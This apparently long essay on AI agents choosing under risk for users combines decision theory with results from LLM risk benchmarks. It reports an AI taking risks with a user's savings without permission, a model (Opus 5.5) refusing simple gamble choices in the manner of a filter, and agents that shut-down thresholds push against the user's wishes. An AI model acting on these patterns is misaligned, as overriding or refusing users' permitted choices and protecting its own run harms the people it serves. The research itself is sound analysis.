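The last column matters because nobody knows a real plan's chance of success to within a few points. An estimate of 60% could be badly wrong without changing a risk-neutral Ana's decision, but an error of five points could reverse the decision for the other two.

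Most people are risk-averse to some degree. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Charles Holt and Susan Laury offered people ten choices between a safer lottery, paying $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, paying $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of winning the higher prize in each lottery rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral person picks the safer lottery four times and then switches. Depending on the version of the experiment, 56–81% of people were risk-averse, 13–29% were risk-neutral and 6–15% liked risk. Hans Binswanger ran lotteries with farmers in India, with prizes that sometimes exceeded a month's income. Nearly all the farmers were risk-averse, and they became more so as the stakes rose. Ana is staking her savings, so an AI that assumed she was risk-neutral would probably be wrong.

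### Is caution part of what a person wants?

Even if two theories can both describe a cautious Ana, it matters which one her AI uses. They give different accounts of what caution is, and this affects what she loses when someone ignores hers.

In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, a survey of this debate, Thoma (2023) describes a patient who values each remaining year of life equally. One treatment is certain to shorten her life by two years. The other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise has no effect on its length, so she loses 1.8 years on average. Many people would take the certain loss, and Thoma considers both choices reasonable. With r(p) = p², the gamble is as bad as losing 3.42 years, since −18 + 0.81 × 18 = −3.42. Expected utility theory can also recommend the certain loss, but only if the utility function treats the later years of an 18-year loss as worse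 than the earlier ones. Since the patient values every year equally, the utility function would then have to describe her attitude to risk as well as how much she values the outcomes.

Some common preferences don't fit expected utility theory at all. The economist Maurice Allais first described these in 1953, and Clatterbuck and colleagues give this version:

| Bet | Chance of $0 | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
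|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| C | 89% | 11% | 0 |
| D | 90% | 0 | 10% |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C. If getting nothing has utility 0, $1 million has utility 1 and $5 million has utility v, then preferring A to B means 1 > 0.89 + 0.1v, so v is below 1.1. Preferring D to C means 0.1v > 0.11, so v is above 1.1. No utility function can meet both conditions. But with r(p) = p² and v = 2, the risk-weighted values are 1 for A, about 0.99 for B, about 0.012 for C and 0.02 for D, which fits both preferences.

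This is evidence that Buchak's theory describes some people better, but not that their preferences are sensible. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn against assuming that any of the formal theories accurately describes a particular user. In experiments, attitudes to risk differ between people, and also between situations for the same person, who may buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

Buchak regards a risk attitude as instrumental, a way of pursuing what one wants and not one of the things wanted. H. Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley disagree because they think people can value or dislike chances for their own sake. Suppose the Ana with logarithmic utility would have declined the plan, but her AI went ahead without asking and the plan succeeded. She now has $250,000. If her caution was instrumental, she got what she wanted in a way she wouldn't have chosen. If she disliked the risk itself,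 the AI gave her something she disliked, even though she came out $150,000 richer.

Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a financial adviser secretly makes a very risky bet with a client's retirement savings and wins. They distinguish whether the adviser deprived the client of something she values from the broader question of whether he wronged her. Ana's AI gambled her savings without permission, and she could object to that whichever theory is right.

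### Choosing for someone else

When Ana picks a plan herself, her own attitude settles the matter. The difficulty starts when she leaves the choice to someone else. Thoma distinguishes three views about what that person should do:

- Deferential: use the attitude of the person you are choosing for, or your best estimate of it.
- Permissive: use any reasonable attitude, including your own.
- Required: use one particular attitude, whatever yours or theirs may be.

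Suppose Ana has only told her AI to "grow my savings", and the AI finds the plan and knows that her utility is logarithmic. On the deferential view it should decline, and on the permissive view it may accept or decline. The answer on the required view depends on which attitude to risk is prescribed. If the AI must be strictly risk neutral, it should accept. If it must be cautious, it might have to decline even if Ana loved risk.

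How people choose for one another doesn't settle which of these views is right. Thoma cites a meta-analysis by Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu, which found that people's predictions of what someone else would choose are largely unrelated to what they choose for that person. People are more cautious when choosing for someone else in some settings and more daring in others. Either most of us regularly fail in a duty to follow the other person's attitude to risk, or no such duty exists.

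There are two main arguments for deferring to Ana's attitude to risk. One is that her attitude helps determine which gambles are in her interest, so a plan that suits a risk-neutral person may not suit her. The other is that respecting her autonomy means choosing as she would. Thoma accepts that both arguments are strong if people care about risk for its own sake, but doubts them if their attitude to risk is only a means to other things they want. In that case, someone who takes a reasonable gamble for Ana is still pursuing what she wants, which is money. Overriding her caution might then be no more disrespectful than ignoring a shopper's habit of always picking the left of two identical lettuces.

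That comparison seems too dismissive. The choice of lettuce has no effect on what the shopper eats, whereas Ana's attitude determines whether she faces a 40% chance of losing most of her savings. Thoma's better argument is that people may not want their representatives to copy their risk attitudes, even if those attitudes are an important part of their character. A cautious person might be glad to have a bolder investor working for her.

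The philosopher Luc Bovens defends the permissive view by appealing to the responsibility people feel when they choose for others. He argues that someone may reasonably refuse a risk the other person would have accepted, because he could not bear being responsible for the bad outcome. Thoma objects that if the decision-maker really may choose which attitude to risk to apply, it is unclear why he may be more cautious than the other person but not more daring. Bovens's argument also applies poorly to an AI, unless the relevant feelings are those of the people who built it.

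### A cautious default, and when to break it

Often nobody knows the other person's attitude to risk. Buchak proposes a "risk principle", under which the chooser should follow the person's attitude if it is known and otherwise choose as the most cautious reasonable person would. "Reasonable" excludes extreme attitudes, so the principle doesn't require avoiding every risk.

To support this, she imagines driving a carpool and finding that the rear seat belts are broken. She would need everyone's permission to drive them without seat belts, but not to make them late by repairing the belts, even if it turned out that they would all have preferred to skip the repair.

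Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that the example generalises. A financial planner who is too cautious also harms the client, who loses the chance of a larger return. If Ana is risk-neutral and her AI passes over the plan by default, she misses an expected gain of $58,000. Treating that as less serious than exposing her to an $80,000 loss already takes a cautious view of gains and losses, but the default was supposed to settle whether to take such a view. The carpool example is persuasive partly because the possible harms are so uneven. Arriving late is a nuisance, but an accident without seat belts could kill someone. Missing out on $150,000 is much more serious than arriving late.

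Buchak has since offered a deeper justification, which Thoma describes. Choosing for Ana under risk is like distributing money between people, except that the people are her possible future selves, one with $250,000 and another with $20,000. Anyone who gives priority to the worst-off will be cautious on Ana's behalf. Thoma replies that if this argument justifies caution when Ana's attitude to risk is unknown, it seems to justify it even after she says she likes risk, because her possible future selves are the same in both cases. In a 2026 conference talk, Buchak again argued that choosing for someone under risk is closely connected to distributing between people, this time with a single schema meant to cover both known and unknown attitudes.

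Lisa Hecht argues in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices* that caution can be the wrong default, and that one may sometimes choose a riskier option for another person even when it doesn't maximise that person's expected utility. The chooser needs a justification that the person could accept however the gamble turns out. Hecht finds this easiest when the person is vulnerable and has only bad options. In Thoma's account of the argument, the gamble must offer some chance of lifting the person above the threshold for a minimally decent life.

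Suppose instead that Ana will be destitute with anything less than $200,000, perhaps because of a debt, and that her plan has only a 30% chance of success. The plan now loses $11,000 on average, but if she keeps her $100,000, she is certain to be destitute. If the plan fails, the AI can tell her that it took the only option with any chance of preventing that.

In this version, though, ordinary expected utility may already favour the gamble, because money below $200,000 does her so little good. Hecht's stronger claim concerns gambles that have lower expected utility than the safe option even after we count everything the person stands to gain. The person could then reply that the safe option was better for her overall, so an AI would need an unusually clear case before using Hecht's argument to go beyond what its user had authorised.

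### The attitude a person wants to have

The most developed argument for deference comes from medicine. In *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, Makins (2023) imagines a doctor who can't tell whether a patient has a mostly harmless condition or a disabling disease. A treatment cures the disease but causes unpleasant side effects in everyone who takes it. Withholding it could lead to the best outcome, with no symptoms and no side effects, or to the worst, while giving it guarantees something in between. At some probabilities of disease, a risk-neutral patient would decline the treatment and a cautious one would take it, even though they agree about how bad each outcome is.

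It is widely accepted that doctors should defer to patients about how good or bad outcomes are. Makins argues that the reasons for this also support deferring to patients' attitudes to risk. If a doctor wants to respect autonomy by choosing roughly as the patient would, she needs to know his attitude to risk, because it helps determine what he would choose. If she wants to benefit him, his preferences matter because they are either part of what is good for him or good evidence of it, and he has preferences about risks as well as outcomes.

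Makins then considers a patient who always plays it safe with his health but wishes he didn't, because he misses out on benefits that require some risk. Another patient habitually takes risks and thinks himself foolhardy. A doctor who copied either attitude would make decisions the patient himself regards as bad. Makins therefore revises the principle so that doctors should defer to the risk attitude the patient endorses on reflection. He believes this also deals with the view that risk attitudes are merely instrumental, because even if someone's caution isn't a desire, he can still have desires about how cautious to be.

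*Reconsidering risk attitudes* (Ryan and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) raises three objections. Doctors often can't find out what attitude a patient would like to have, particularly if he has never expressed one, is uncomfortable discussing it or is unconscious. There is also no obvious place to stop, since a person can have attitudes about his attitudes, and further attitudes about those. And the proposal may be more paternalistic than it looks, because it treats preferences as autonomous only on the limited occasions when someone has reflected on his own attitude to risk.

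The regress is the least worrying of these objections. Few people have third-order views about their appetite for risk, and a doctor can stop where the patient's own reflection stops. The charge of paternalism is more serious. A doctor could answer it by following the patient's ordinary attitude unless the patient has clearly disowned it, but then the revised principle would rarely change what the doctor does. One might also object that medicine aims at health as well as satisfied preferences, and that a doctor isn't supposed to decide as the patient would.

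In *Defending deference*, Makins (2023) groups his critics' points under two themes: whether his view defers too much or too little to patients, and how anyone could discover the relevant attitudes. He notes that a theory that ties well-being or autonomy too closely to people's actual preferences has to deal with preferences that seem obviously bad for them. Ryan and Blumenthal-Barby worry about the opposite error of looking so far behind those preferences that one stops listening to people. On the second theme, Makins pointed out in his original article that financial planners, management consultants and governments have methods for measuring risk attitudes, and he saw good reason to think something similar could work in healthcare. That helps with patients who can answer questions, but not much with those who are unconscious.

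Attitudes can also change as a result of the decision. *What to do when a transformative experience might change your attitudes* (2023), a blog post, describes an unconscious patient in urgent need of treatment and a doctor who doesn't know which of two ailments is responsible. If what happens next may change how the patient feels about risk, the doctor has to choose between the attitude the patient had on arrival and the one he might have when he wakes up. Similarly, after losing $80,000, Ana might become much more cautious and sincerely say that she would never have wanted such a plan. If we judged her AI by that later attitude, we would be using the result to judge the choice.

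None of this permits an AI to overrule Ana once she has decided. Makins is discussing choices doctors make for patients, and he notes the general agreement that people may make healthcare choices for themselves that others think unwise. If Ana had told her AI in January that she wanted to stop gambling and then ordered this plan in March, the AI could reasonably remind her of that, but the choice would still be hers.

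### A proxy or a tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two broad designs for AI systems. In one, the AI is the user's proxy, so it should learn her risk attitude and act on it, much as a good personal assistant does. In the other, the AI is an off-the-shelf tool. Its developer sets the risk attitude or keeps it within narrow limits, and users choose among a few versions after seeing how each has performed.

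Their model for the tool is the choice of funds in a retirement plan. They reproduce a table from the broker Charles Schwab that compares three hypothetical portfolios over the years 1970 to 2014:

| | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in stocks | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Average return per year | 8.1% | 9.4% | 10.0% |
| Largest loss | 14.0% | 32.3% | 44.4% |

An ordinary investor can see roughly what she is choosing. The experts have also limited her options before she starts by offering no all-stock portfolio.

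The designs differ most when a user's attitude is extreme. Suppose Ana loves risk and has the risk function r(p) = √p, which gives small chances far more weight than their probability. Someone offers her a 5% chance of $1 million, or else nothing, in exchange for her whole $100,000. The gamble returns $50,000 on average, but its risk-weighted value to her is √0.05 × $1 million, or about $224,000, so she strongly prefers it to keeping her money.

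A pure proxy would buy it for her. A proxy with guardrails, another option Clatterbuck and colleagues consider, would follow her attitude to risk only up to some limit. With a tool, she would probably never see the gamble, because none of the available versions would take that much risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues ask whether it would be responsible to sell an AI investor that put everything into lottery tickets or fashionable crypto coins, and they think developers must at least consider setting limits.

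Clatterbuck and colleagues argue partly by analogy with self-driving cars, saying that nobody should build one that drives 30 miles per hour over the speed limit just because its owner likes to. But a speeding car endangers other people, whereas Ana's gamble mainly endangers Ana, so the case for stopping her has to be paternalistic, which they acknowledge is controversial. Their comparison with a human adviser is more helpful. An adviser can't prevent a client from putting all their savings into crypto, but he doesn't have to help. If an AI declines on the same grounds and tells Ana so, she can still buy the gamble elsewhere.

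Guardrails can also exclude plans that are sensible for some people. Ana's original plan had a 40% chance of losing 80% of her savings, far more than the largest loss of the aggressive portfolio. A developer who used that portfolio as the limit would forbid the plan to everyone, including a risk-neutral Ana, who would value it at $158,000.

Extreme caution causes a different problem. If Ana judged every plan by its worst outcome, she would refuse to risk her $100,000 even for a 99% chance of ending up with $250,000. A proxy would leave her money where it was. The developer of a tool might offer nothing safer than the conservative portfolio, which she would also refuse. Neither design would cause her a loss, but Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that people who play safe with every investment tend to end up with much less in the long run. If Ana also fears being poor when she retires, her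 AI can't defer to both fears and has to decide which matters more.

On balance, Clatterbuck and colleagues think the tool has considerable strengths, partly because a good proxy would be hard to build. People's answers to questions about imaginary lotteries vary with the method and don't predict their real choices well. Asking people directly how willing they are to take risks works better. It only sorts them into rough groups, but a menu of tools needs only about that much detail. OpenAI funded the report, and the report's conclusion leaves developers with more control. Clatterbuck and colleagues also argue, though, that developers who shape an AI's attitude to risk share responsibility for what it does.

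### When the AI fills the gap

In the original case, Ana heard the odds and ordered the plan. Nobody chose for her, so the AI's own attitude to risk made no difference, and neither did the debate about choosing for others.

If Ana had only said "grow my savings", the AI couldn't have decided what to do from the odds alone. It would take the plan if it were risk-neutral and leave the money alone if it had logarithmic utility, so its decision would depend on the attitude its training or its developer had given it. Suppose it took the plan, carried out every trade correctly and lost. Ana's choice and bad luck wouldn't fully explain the loss, because the AI chose how much of her money to risk for the goal she gave it.

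That alone doesn't make the AI's conduct wrong. On the permissive view, the AI could act on any reasonable attitude to risk. On Buchak's default, it should have left the money alone if a reasonable person could be cautious enough to decline. On strict risk neutrality, it would have been wrong to decline the plan. On the deferential view, it should at least have tried to find out what Ana wanted. These verdicts would be the same if the plan had succeeded.

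An AI can also make part of the choice when its instructions seem complete. If it looks at twenty plans and shows Ana only the three it considers sensible, it has applied an attitude to risk before she sees anything. Its wording can also affect what she chooses. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against an epidemic that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72% chose the certain option, but when the same outcomes were described as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. An AI that told Ana about "a 60% chance of gaining $150,000" without mentioning the 40% chance of losing $80,000 would be giving her accurate odds while nudging her toward the plan.

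The AI can avoid most of this by asking Ana. It could describe both outcomes in terms of what she would have left, then ask whether she would rather have the plan or a guaranteed $95,000. If she prefers the $95,000, her certainty equivalent is below what she already has, and she should keep her money. Her answer is better evidence than one about an imaginary lottery, because it concerns a real plan and her own savings. If the AI goes ahead without asking, the AI has decided for her that the gamble is worth taking.

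## Do current AI systems follow their user's attitude to risk or their own?

When an instruction like "grow my savings" doesn't specify how much risk to take, current AI systems mostly act on a default attitude to risk that comes from their training. In several experiments, this default varied a lot between models. Telling a model to be cautious or bold usually shifts its choices in that direction, but there is much less evidence that a model can match a particular person's attitude to risk.

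These experiments test how AI systems choose, so we can learn little from them about how well an AI carries out a plan someone else has chosen. They matter for the decisions Ana leaves to her AI.

### An even gamble for tokens

The most detailed measurements come from Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*. They told a model it was playing a game and asked it to choose between a gamble and a sure amount. The gamble had a 50% chance of paying 20 tokens (points with no value outside the game) and otherwise paid nothing, so it was worth 10 tokens on average. The sure amount ranged from 5 to 15 tokens, and they repeated each of the eleven offers 50 times. The point where the model switched from the gamble to the sure amount gives its certainty equivalent.

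A risk-neutral model gambles when the sure amount is 9 and is indifferent between the two options at 10. If it takes the sure 10, its switching point lies between 9 and 10, so a measured switching point of about 9.5 means risk neutrality.

OpenAI's full-size models have moved closer to risk neutrality, which here means a certainty equivalent of 10 tokens. GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57, so it would typically take a sure 8 tokens over a gamble worth 10 on average. GPT-5.1 reached 9.29 and GPT-5.6 reached 9.49. The smaller versions changed less steadily, with GPT-4.1 mini at 10.02 and GPT-5.4 nano at 7.06, but by GPT-5.6 every size was within about half a token of neutrality.

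Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models increasingly calculate the averages and pick the option with the higher one. Older models were closer to risk-neutral when they saw all eleven offers at once and when they wrote out their reasoning before answering, both of which make the calculation easier. In realistic scenarios, the older models could usually calculate the averages too, but then chose based on the story instead. Two other AI models classified the explanations given for these choices. Among GPT answers that chose the higher average, the share whose explanations never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model's explanation may not reflect how it actually reached its choice.

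If the suspicion is right, risk neutrality is a side effect of a calculation and a poor default for most users. An AI that immediately calculates the average outcome could easily miss that Ana needs $90,000 next month for an operation.

The token results also don't carry over neatly to larger sums of money. In another test, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average, and the average rose from $10 to $10 million. The table shows roughly how much of the average each model would give up for certainty:

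| Model | At $10 | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |

For comparison, the version of Ana who declines her plan has logarithmic utility and would be staking everything she has, so she would give up about 13% whatever the amount. The same vague instruction could therefore lead one company's model to take the gamble and another's to decline it. Ana also shouldn't assume that an AI she tries out with $1,000 would treat her life savings the same way.

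### Caution and refusal at Anthropic

Claude Opus 5, from Anthropic, is the main exception to the trend towards risk neutrality. Mikaelson and colleagues gave models thirteen realistic scenarios, and Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of them. In one, an AI system could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or accept an even chance of making 80 or 10, which averages 45. Opus 5 chose the guaranteed 14, explaining that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake and that oversight catches its errors.

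This may not be risk aversion. Someone who likes gambling but doesn't want more autonomy has no reason to gamble for it. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate a model's attitude to risk from how much it values each extra unit of the payoff.

Opus 5 was also the least stable of the four frontier models tested for stability. Across repeats of the token game, its certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.312 tokens, compared with at most 0.034 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. (One sentence in the paper calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but a higher standard deviation means less stable.) Showing the eleven offers together instead of separately moved its certainty equivalent by about 1.5 tokens, as much as many of the differences between models.

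Its successor, Opus 5.5, often refused to choose, doing so every time when the tokens were its own and 69% of the time when they were for a person. It refused the autonomy question on 89% of attempts when the gamble came first and on 1% when the sure option came first. It also refused up to a third of the time on some gambles with no story attached. A cautious chooser would take the sure amount, so these refusals look more like a safety filter reacting to the wording than the more extreme risk aversion that Mikaelson and colleagues describe in their introduction. For this reason, they left the model out of their main analysis.

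### When the payoff goes to a person

An AI working for Ana is gambling with her money, so the more relevant test is what a model does when somebody else receives the tokens. Mikaelson and colleagues asked nine models to choose for themselves, for a human, and for another AI, estimating in the last two cases what the recipient would prefer. These are the certainty equivalents for six of the nine:

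| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu AI) | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

These models were more cautious for a person than for themselves, except GPT-5.6 Sol, which made no meaningful distinction. Neither did Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro or Qwen3-8B. When Mikaelson and colleagues also told the models that each of the person's tokens was worth $10, Gemini became more cautious by another 0.67 tokens and GPT-5.6 Sol still didn't change.

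Most people are risk-averse, so the five models that shifted probably made the better guess about an unknown person. But the prompt didn't describe the person's attitude to risk, so the models could only go by what people are like in general. Kimi K3 would presumably have been just as cautious for a user who loves risk. We can't tell from this test whether any of the models would have followed a particular user's wishes.

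### Can an instruction change the attitude?

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities*, gave ten language models the lottery choices that Holt and Laury had used with people. They told the models to be highly cautious in one condition and to be an adventure-seeker who loves risk in another. Most models' choices changed a lot between the two conditions, but those of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, hardly changed. DeepSeek-chat became risk-seeking when told to avoid risk, which would be worse for a user like Ana than ignoring her attitude to risk.

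Moving between two extremes is also easier than matching a real person, who is usually somewhere in the middle. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) comes closer to testing this by checking whether models' answers suit a described persona's risk attitude. They did reasonably well in simple situations and worse in more complex economic decisions. Further training on preferred and rejected answers helped with some of the problems involving losses.

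Training can also change a model's attitude to risk without anyone intending it. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) tested 50 models on five tasks. In one task, the model had $10 and could bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the amount bet. Each dollar bet gains about 15 cents on average, so a risk-neutral model would bet all $10. Some models did so consistently, and others bet little or nothing.

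Ouyang and colleagues then trained several models further to be harmless, helpful and honest. Across five major models, a 10% rise in the ethics score went with a 2% to 8% fall in appetite for risk. The extra caution remained even when the researchers told the models to be more risk-loving. This is compatible with Mazyaki's results, because an instruction can make a model bolder and still leave it more cautious than it would be without the extra training.

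The five models included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are now old. GPT-5.6 is almost exactly risk-neutral on the token gamble, though OpenAI has presumably given it plenty of safety training too, so such training doesn't always make a model cautious. The finding is still a warning for anyone who adjusts an AI to a user's attitude to risk, because a later safety update could undo the adjustment without anyone noticing.

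Developers can also directly train a model to have a chosen attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation. In their example, one option returns 5% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other returns 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. Every model was risk-averse, but how much varied by developer. The researchers then retrained one open model towards preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched them.

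All twelve models in Buchanan and Foster's study were risk-averse, whereas Mikaelson and colleagues found many near neutrality. The subject matter could explain part of the difference. In Mikaelson's study, a pension investment was the scenario most likely to make models cautious, and it moved even GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash well away from neutrality. Buchanan and Foster also required an immediate one-letter answer, which left no room for written reasoning and may have contributed. A model that looks neutral in a token game may still be cautious about investments.

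### Finding out what the user wants

An AI has to learn Ana's attitude to risk before it can follow it. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare three kinds of evidence: what a person has done, what she says about herself, and how she chooses between imaginary lotteries. Each suits a different way of adjusting the AI. The AI can imitate Ana's past decisions, take a description of her in its instructions, or learn from her ratings of the options it shows her.

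Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against relying on lottery questions, although these seem the most precise because they can yield a certainty equivalent directly. Holt and Laury found that people were more cautious with real money than in hypothetical choices, and that their caution grew with the stakes only when the money was real. Different lottery methods also rank the same people differently from most to least cautious.

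A survey of about 22,000 people in Germany by Thomas Dohmen and colleagues supports asking people directly about their attitude to risk. A simple question about willingness to take risks gave a fairly reliable estimate of a person's general attitude. Reports of smoking, traffic offences and choice of occupation were also informative. These measures predicted how people behaved in experiments with real payoffs.

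An advantage of past behaviour is that the person faced real consequences. If Ana has used a trading app for years, its records don't depend on her memory or on how she wants to appear. But they may not show which alternatives she considered or whether she was happy with the result. And if she has only ever made small trades, they may be a poor guide to what she would do with all her savings.

A person's attitude to risk also varies between areas of life. In Dohmen's data, a single underlying trait explained only about 60% of the variation in people's answers about areas such as health, driving and money. The same person could therefore risk missing a flight and still be very careful with her pension.

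Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest starting with a rough classification, in which the user rates her willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and gets one of five ready-made agents. For an international flight, the most cautious agent would have her arrive six hours early, the average agent three hours early, and the boldest agent one hour early. The agent can then learn from her choices and feedback, but what it learns about her investments shouldn't affect how it handles her health.

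A score from 0 to 10 is too coarse for a decision as large as Ana's. The AI would do better to ask about the plan itself, as with the earlier question about a guaranteed $95,000. Clatterbuck and colleagues also recommend making questions as close to real decisions as possible.

An AI could instead try to infer her attitude from a profile. But when Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues had models rate users' appetite for investment risk in *Evaluating AI for Finance*, the scores varied significantly with details such as country and gender, which the researchers say should not affect the rating. Mazyaki and colleagues, by contrast, regard it as human-like when a model becomes more cautious after being told it is a woman, since many studies find that women are more risk-averse on average. Such averages might help an AI simulate a population, but they are a bad reason to give Ana a more cautious plan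 when the AI could just ask her.

### From lottery answers to real work

Mikaelson and colleagues used only gambles with even odds, so their results don't directly cover Ana's 60% chance or the small chances of disaster that matter most for safety. They also say there is no guarantee that a model's answers about lotteries predict what it will do as an agent, acting over many steps with little supervision. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) uses questions closer to such work, casting the model as a financial adviser acting for a user or as an agent choosing between a safe plan and one that could lead to large losses.

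Even an AI that knows Ana's attitude to risk may depart from it if it faces limits that she doesn't. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, model agents whose run ends when they exhaust a resource. They show that an agent can become more cautious or more reckless than the person it works for because it can't gain anything more once the run ends, even if it has no fear of being shut down.

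Suppose an operator shuts down any trading agent whose account falls below $30,000. Ana's plan then has a 40% chance of getting the agent shut down, so an agent trained to maximise its total profit might decline the plan even if Ana is risk-neutral and wants it. Now suppose the operator instead shuts down any agent that hasn't reached $200,000 by the end of the month. Leaving Ana's $100,000 untouched guarantees a shutdown, so the agent has a reason to stake all of it on a gamble with a 10% chance of $250,000 and a 90% chance of nothing, which would leave Ana with $25,000 on average.

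## Does the answer change when one AI takes the same gamble for many people?

Suppose 1,000 people in Ana's position hear the same odds from the same AI and order the same plan. Each faces the same gamble she did, but the result for the group depends on whether the plans succeed or fail independently or together.

### One plan, 1,000 customers

If the results are independent, about 600 people end up with $250,000 and about 400 with $20,000. The number of losers has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 15, so it will almost certainly be between 340 and 460. For one person, the standard deviation of final wealth is $230,000 × √(0.6 × 0.4), or about $112,700. Averaging 1,000 results divides this by √1,000, so the group's average wealth has a standard deviation of about $3,600 around its expected value of $158,000. Together, the winners gain about $90 million and the losers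 lose about $32 million.

Now suppose the AI puts everyone's money into the same asset. There is a 60% chance that all 1,000 people end up with $250,000 and a 40% chance that they all end up with $20,000.

| | Independent results | Same asset |
|---|---|---|
| Expected average wealth | $158,000 | $158,000 |
| Standard deviation of the average | About $3,600 | About $112,700 |
| Chance that the group loses money overall | Practically zero | 40% |
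| Chance that at least one person loses | Practically 100% | 40% |

Ana can't tell from her own odds which of these groups she is in. Real cases usually fall in between. If the correlation between any two customers' results is just 0.1, the standard deviation of the average is about $36,000, and adding a million more customers would hardly reduce it.

An AI's mistakes also affect all its customers. A wrong estimate of the odds doesn't average out across a large group the way luck does. If the true chance of success were 30% and not 60%, the 1,000 people with independent results would almost certainly lose money as a group, with an average total loss of about $11 million.

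### Is the AI standing in for the user or the designer?

These 1,000 people chose the plan themselves. If they had only said "grow my savings", the AI would have to choose for them, and whoever set its attitude to risk would in effect have chosen for them all. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the question of whom such an AI acts for. It might act for its user or the person who would otherwise have made the decision, such as a driver, or for someone who controls many copies, such as its designer or a regulator.

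In one of Thoma's examples, an AI at a rescue centre must send a team to one of two accidents. At one, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The riskier mission saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma thinks a human coordinator could reasonably prefer the certain rescue. She finds this preference even harder to fault if the chance of saving three is 34%, although the riskier mission still saves slightly more people on average.

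A designer has to decide how the AI will make this choice every time it arises. Over 100 independent emergencies, the cautious rule saves exactly 100 people and the risk-neutral rule saves 150 on average. The chance that the risk-neutral rule saves fewer people than the cautious rule is about 0.04%, which is below the 0.5% bound Thoma gives.

Her other example is a self-driving car that can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Many drivers would stay in lane to rule out killing two. But over 100,000 independent cases, staying in lane kills 300 people on average, while changing lanes kills 200 on average and has about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250.

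Users would sometimes be glad to let the designer decide for everyone. If every owner sets her car to protect its passengers at other people's expense, they may all be worse off than if every car had the same, more considerate setting. In Thoma's examples, however, nobody's odds or outcomes depend on what the other copies of the AI do, so a cautious user gains nothing when the designer's rule overrides her choice.

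Developers usually train an AI to maximise its expected score on an objective. Thoma points out that this makes the AI risk-neutral about whatever the score measures, so developers have tacitly adopted the designer's perspective.

### When the designer would overrule Ana

The two perspectives may or may not conflict over Ana's plan, depending on why she is cautious. If she is cautious because each extra dollar matters less to her, and her utility is logarithmic, a designer who cares about users' utility should decline the plan too. Across 1,000 people like her with independent results, the plan would have a more than 99% chance of lowering average utility, even though it would raise average wealth. Thoma's argument supports risk neutrality about what matters to people, which isn't necessarily risk neutrality about money.

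The conflict appears when people are cautious about risk itself. Suppose each customer values every dollar equally but has the risk function r(p) = p^2.5. The plan is then worth only about $84,000 to each of them, so each would decline it. This much caution is within the limits Buchak proposes. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2024) reports her suggestion that a reasonable person could give a 50% chance about one-sixth of the weight of a certainty, and p^2.5 gives it slightly more. The designer, however, sees an almost certain gain of about $58 million for people who value every dollar equally, and would take the plan for all of them.

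That near-certainty applies only to the total, and none of the 1,000 people receives the average. If they pooled their results, each would get about $158,000, and even the cautious ones should accept the gamble. Without pooling, the designer has to treat one customer's gain as making up for another's loss. This is easier to accept for a rescue service, whose job is to save as many people as it can, than for an AI that each customer uses to manage her own money.

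The argument also requires the gambles to be independent, as Thoma stipulates. If all the accounts hold the same asset, the designer faces Ana's gamble with 1,000 times as much money at stake, and neither pooling the accounts nor adding customers makes a good total more likely. But a single user may have the same reason as the designer to be risk-neutral if her AI makes many small, independent trades for her.

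### Sharing responsibility

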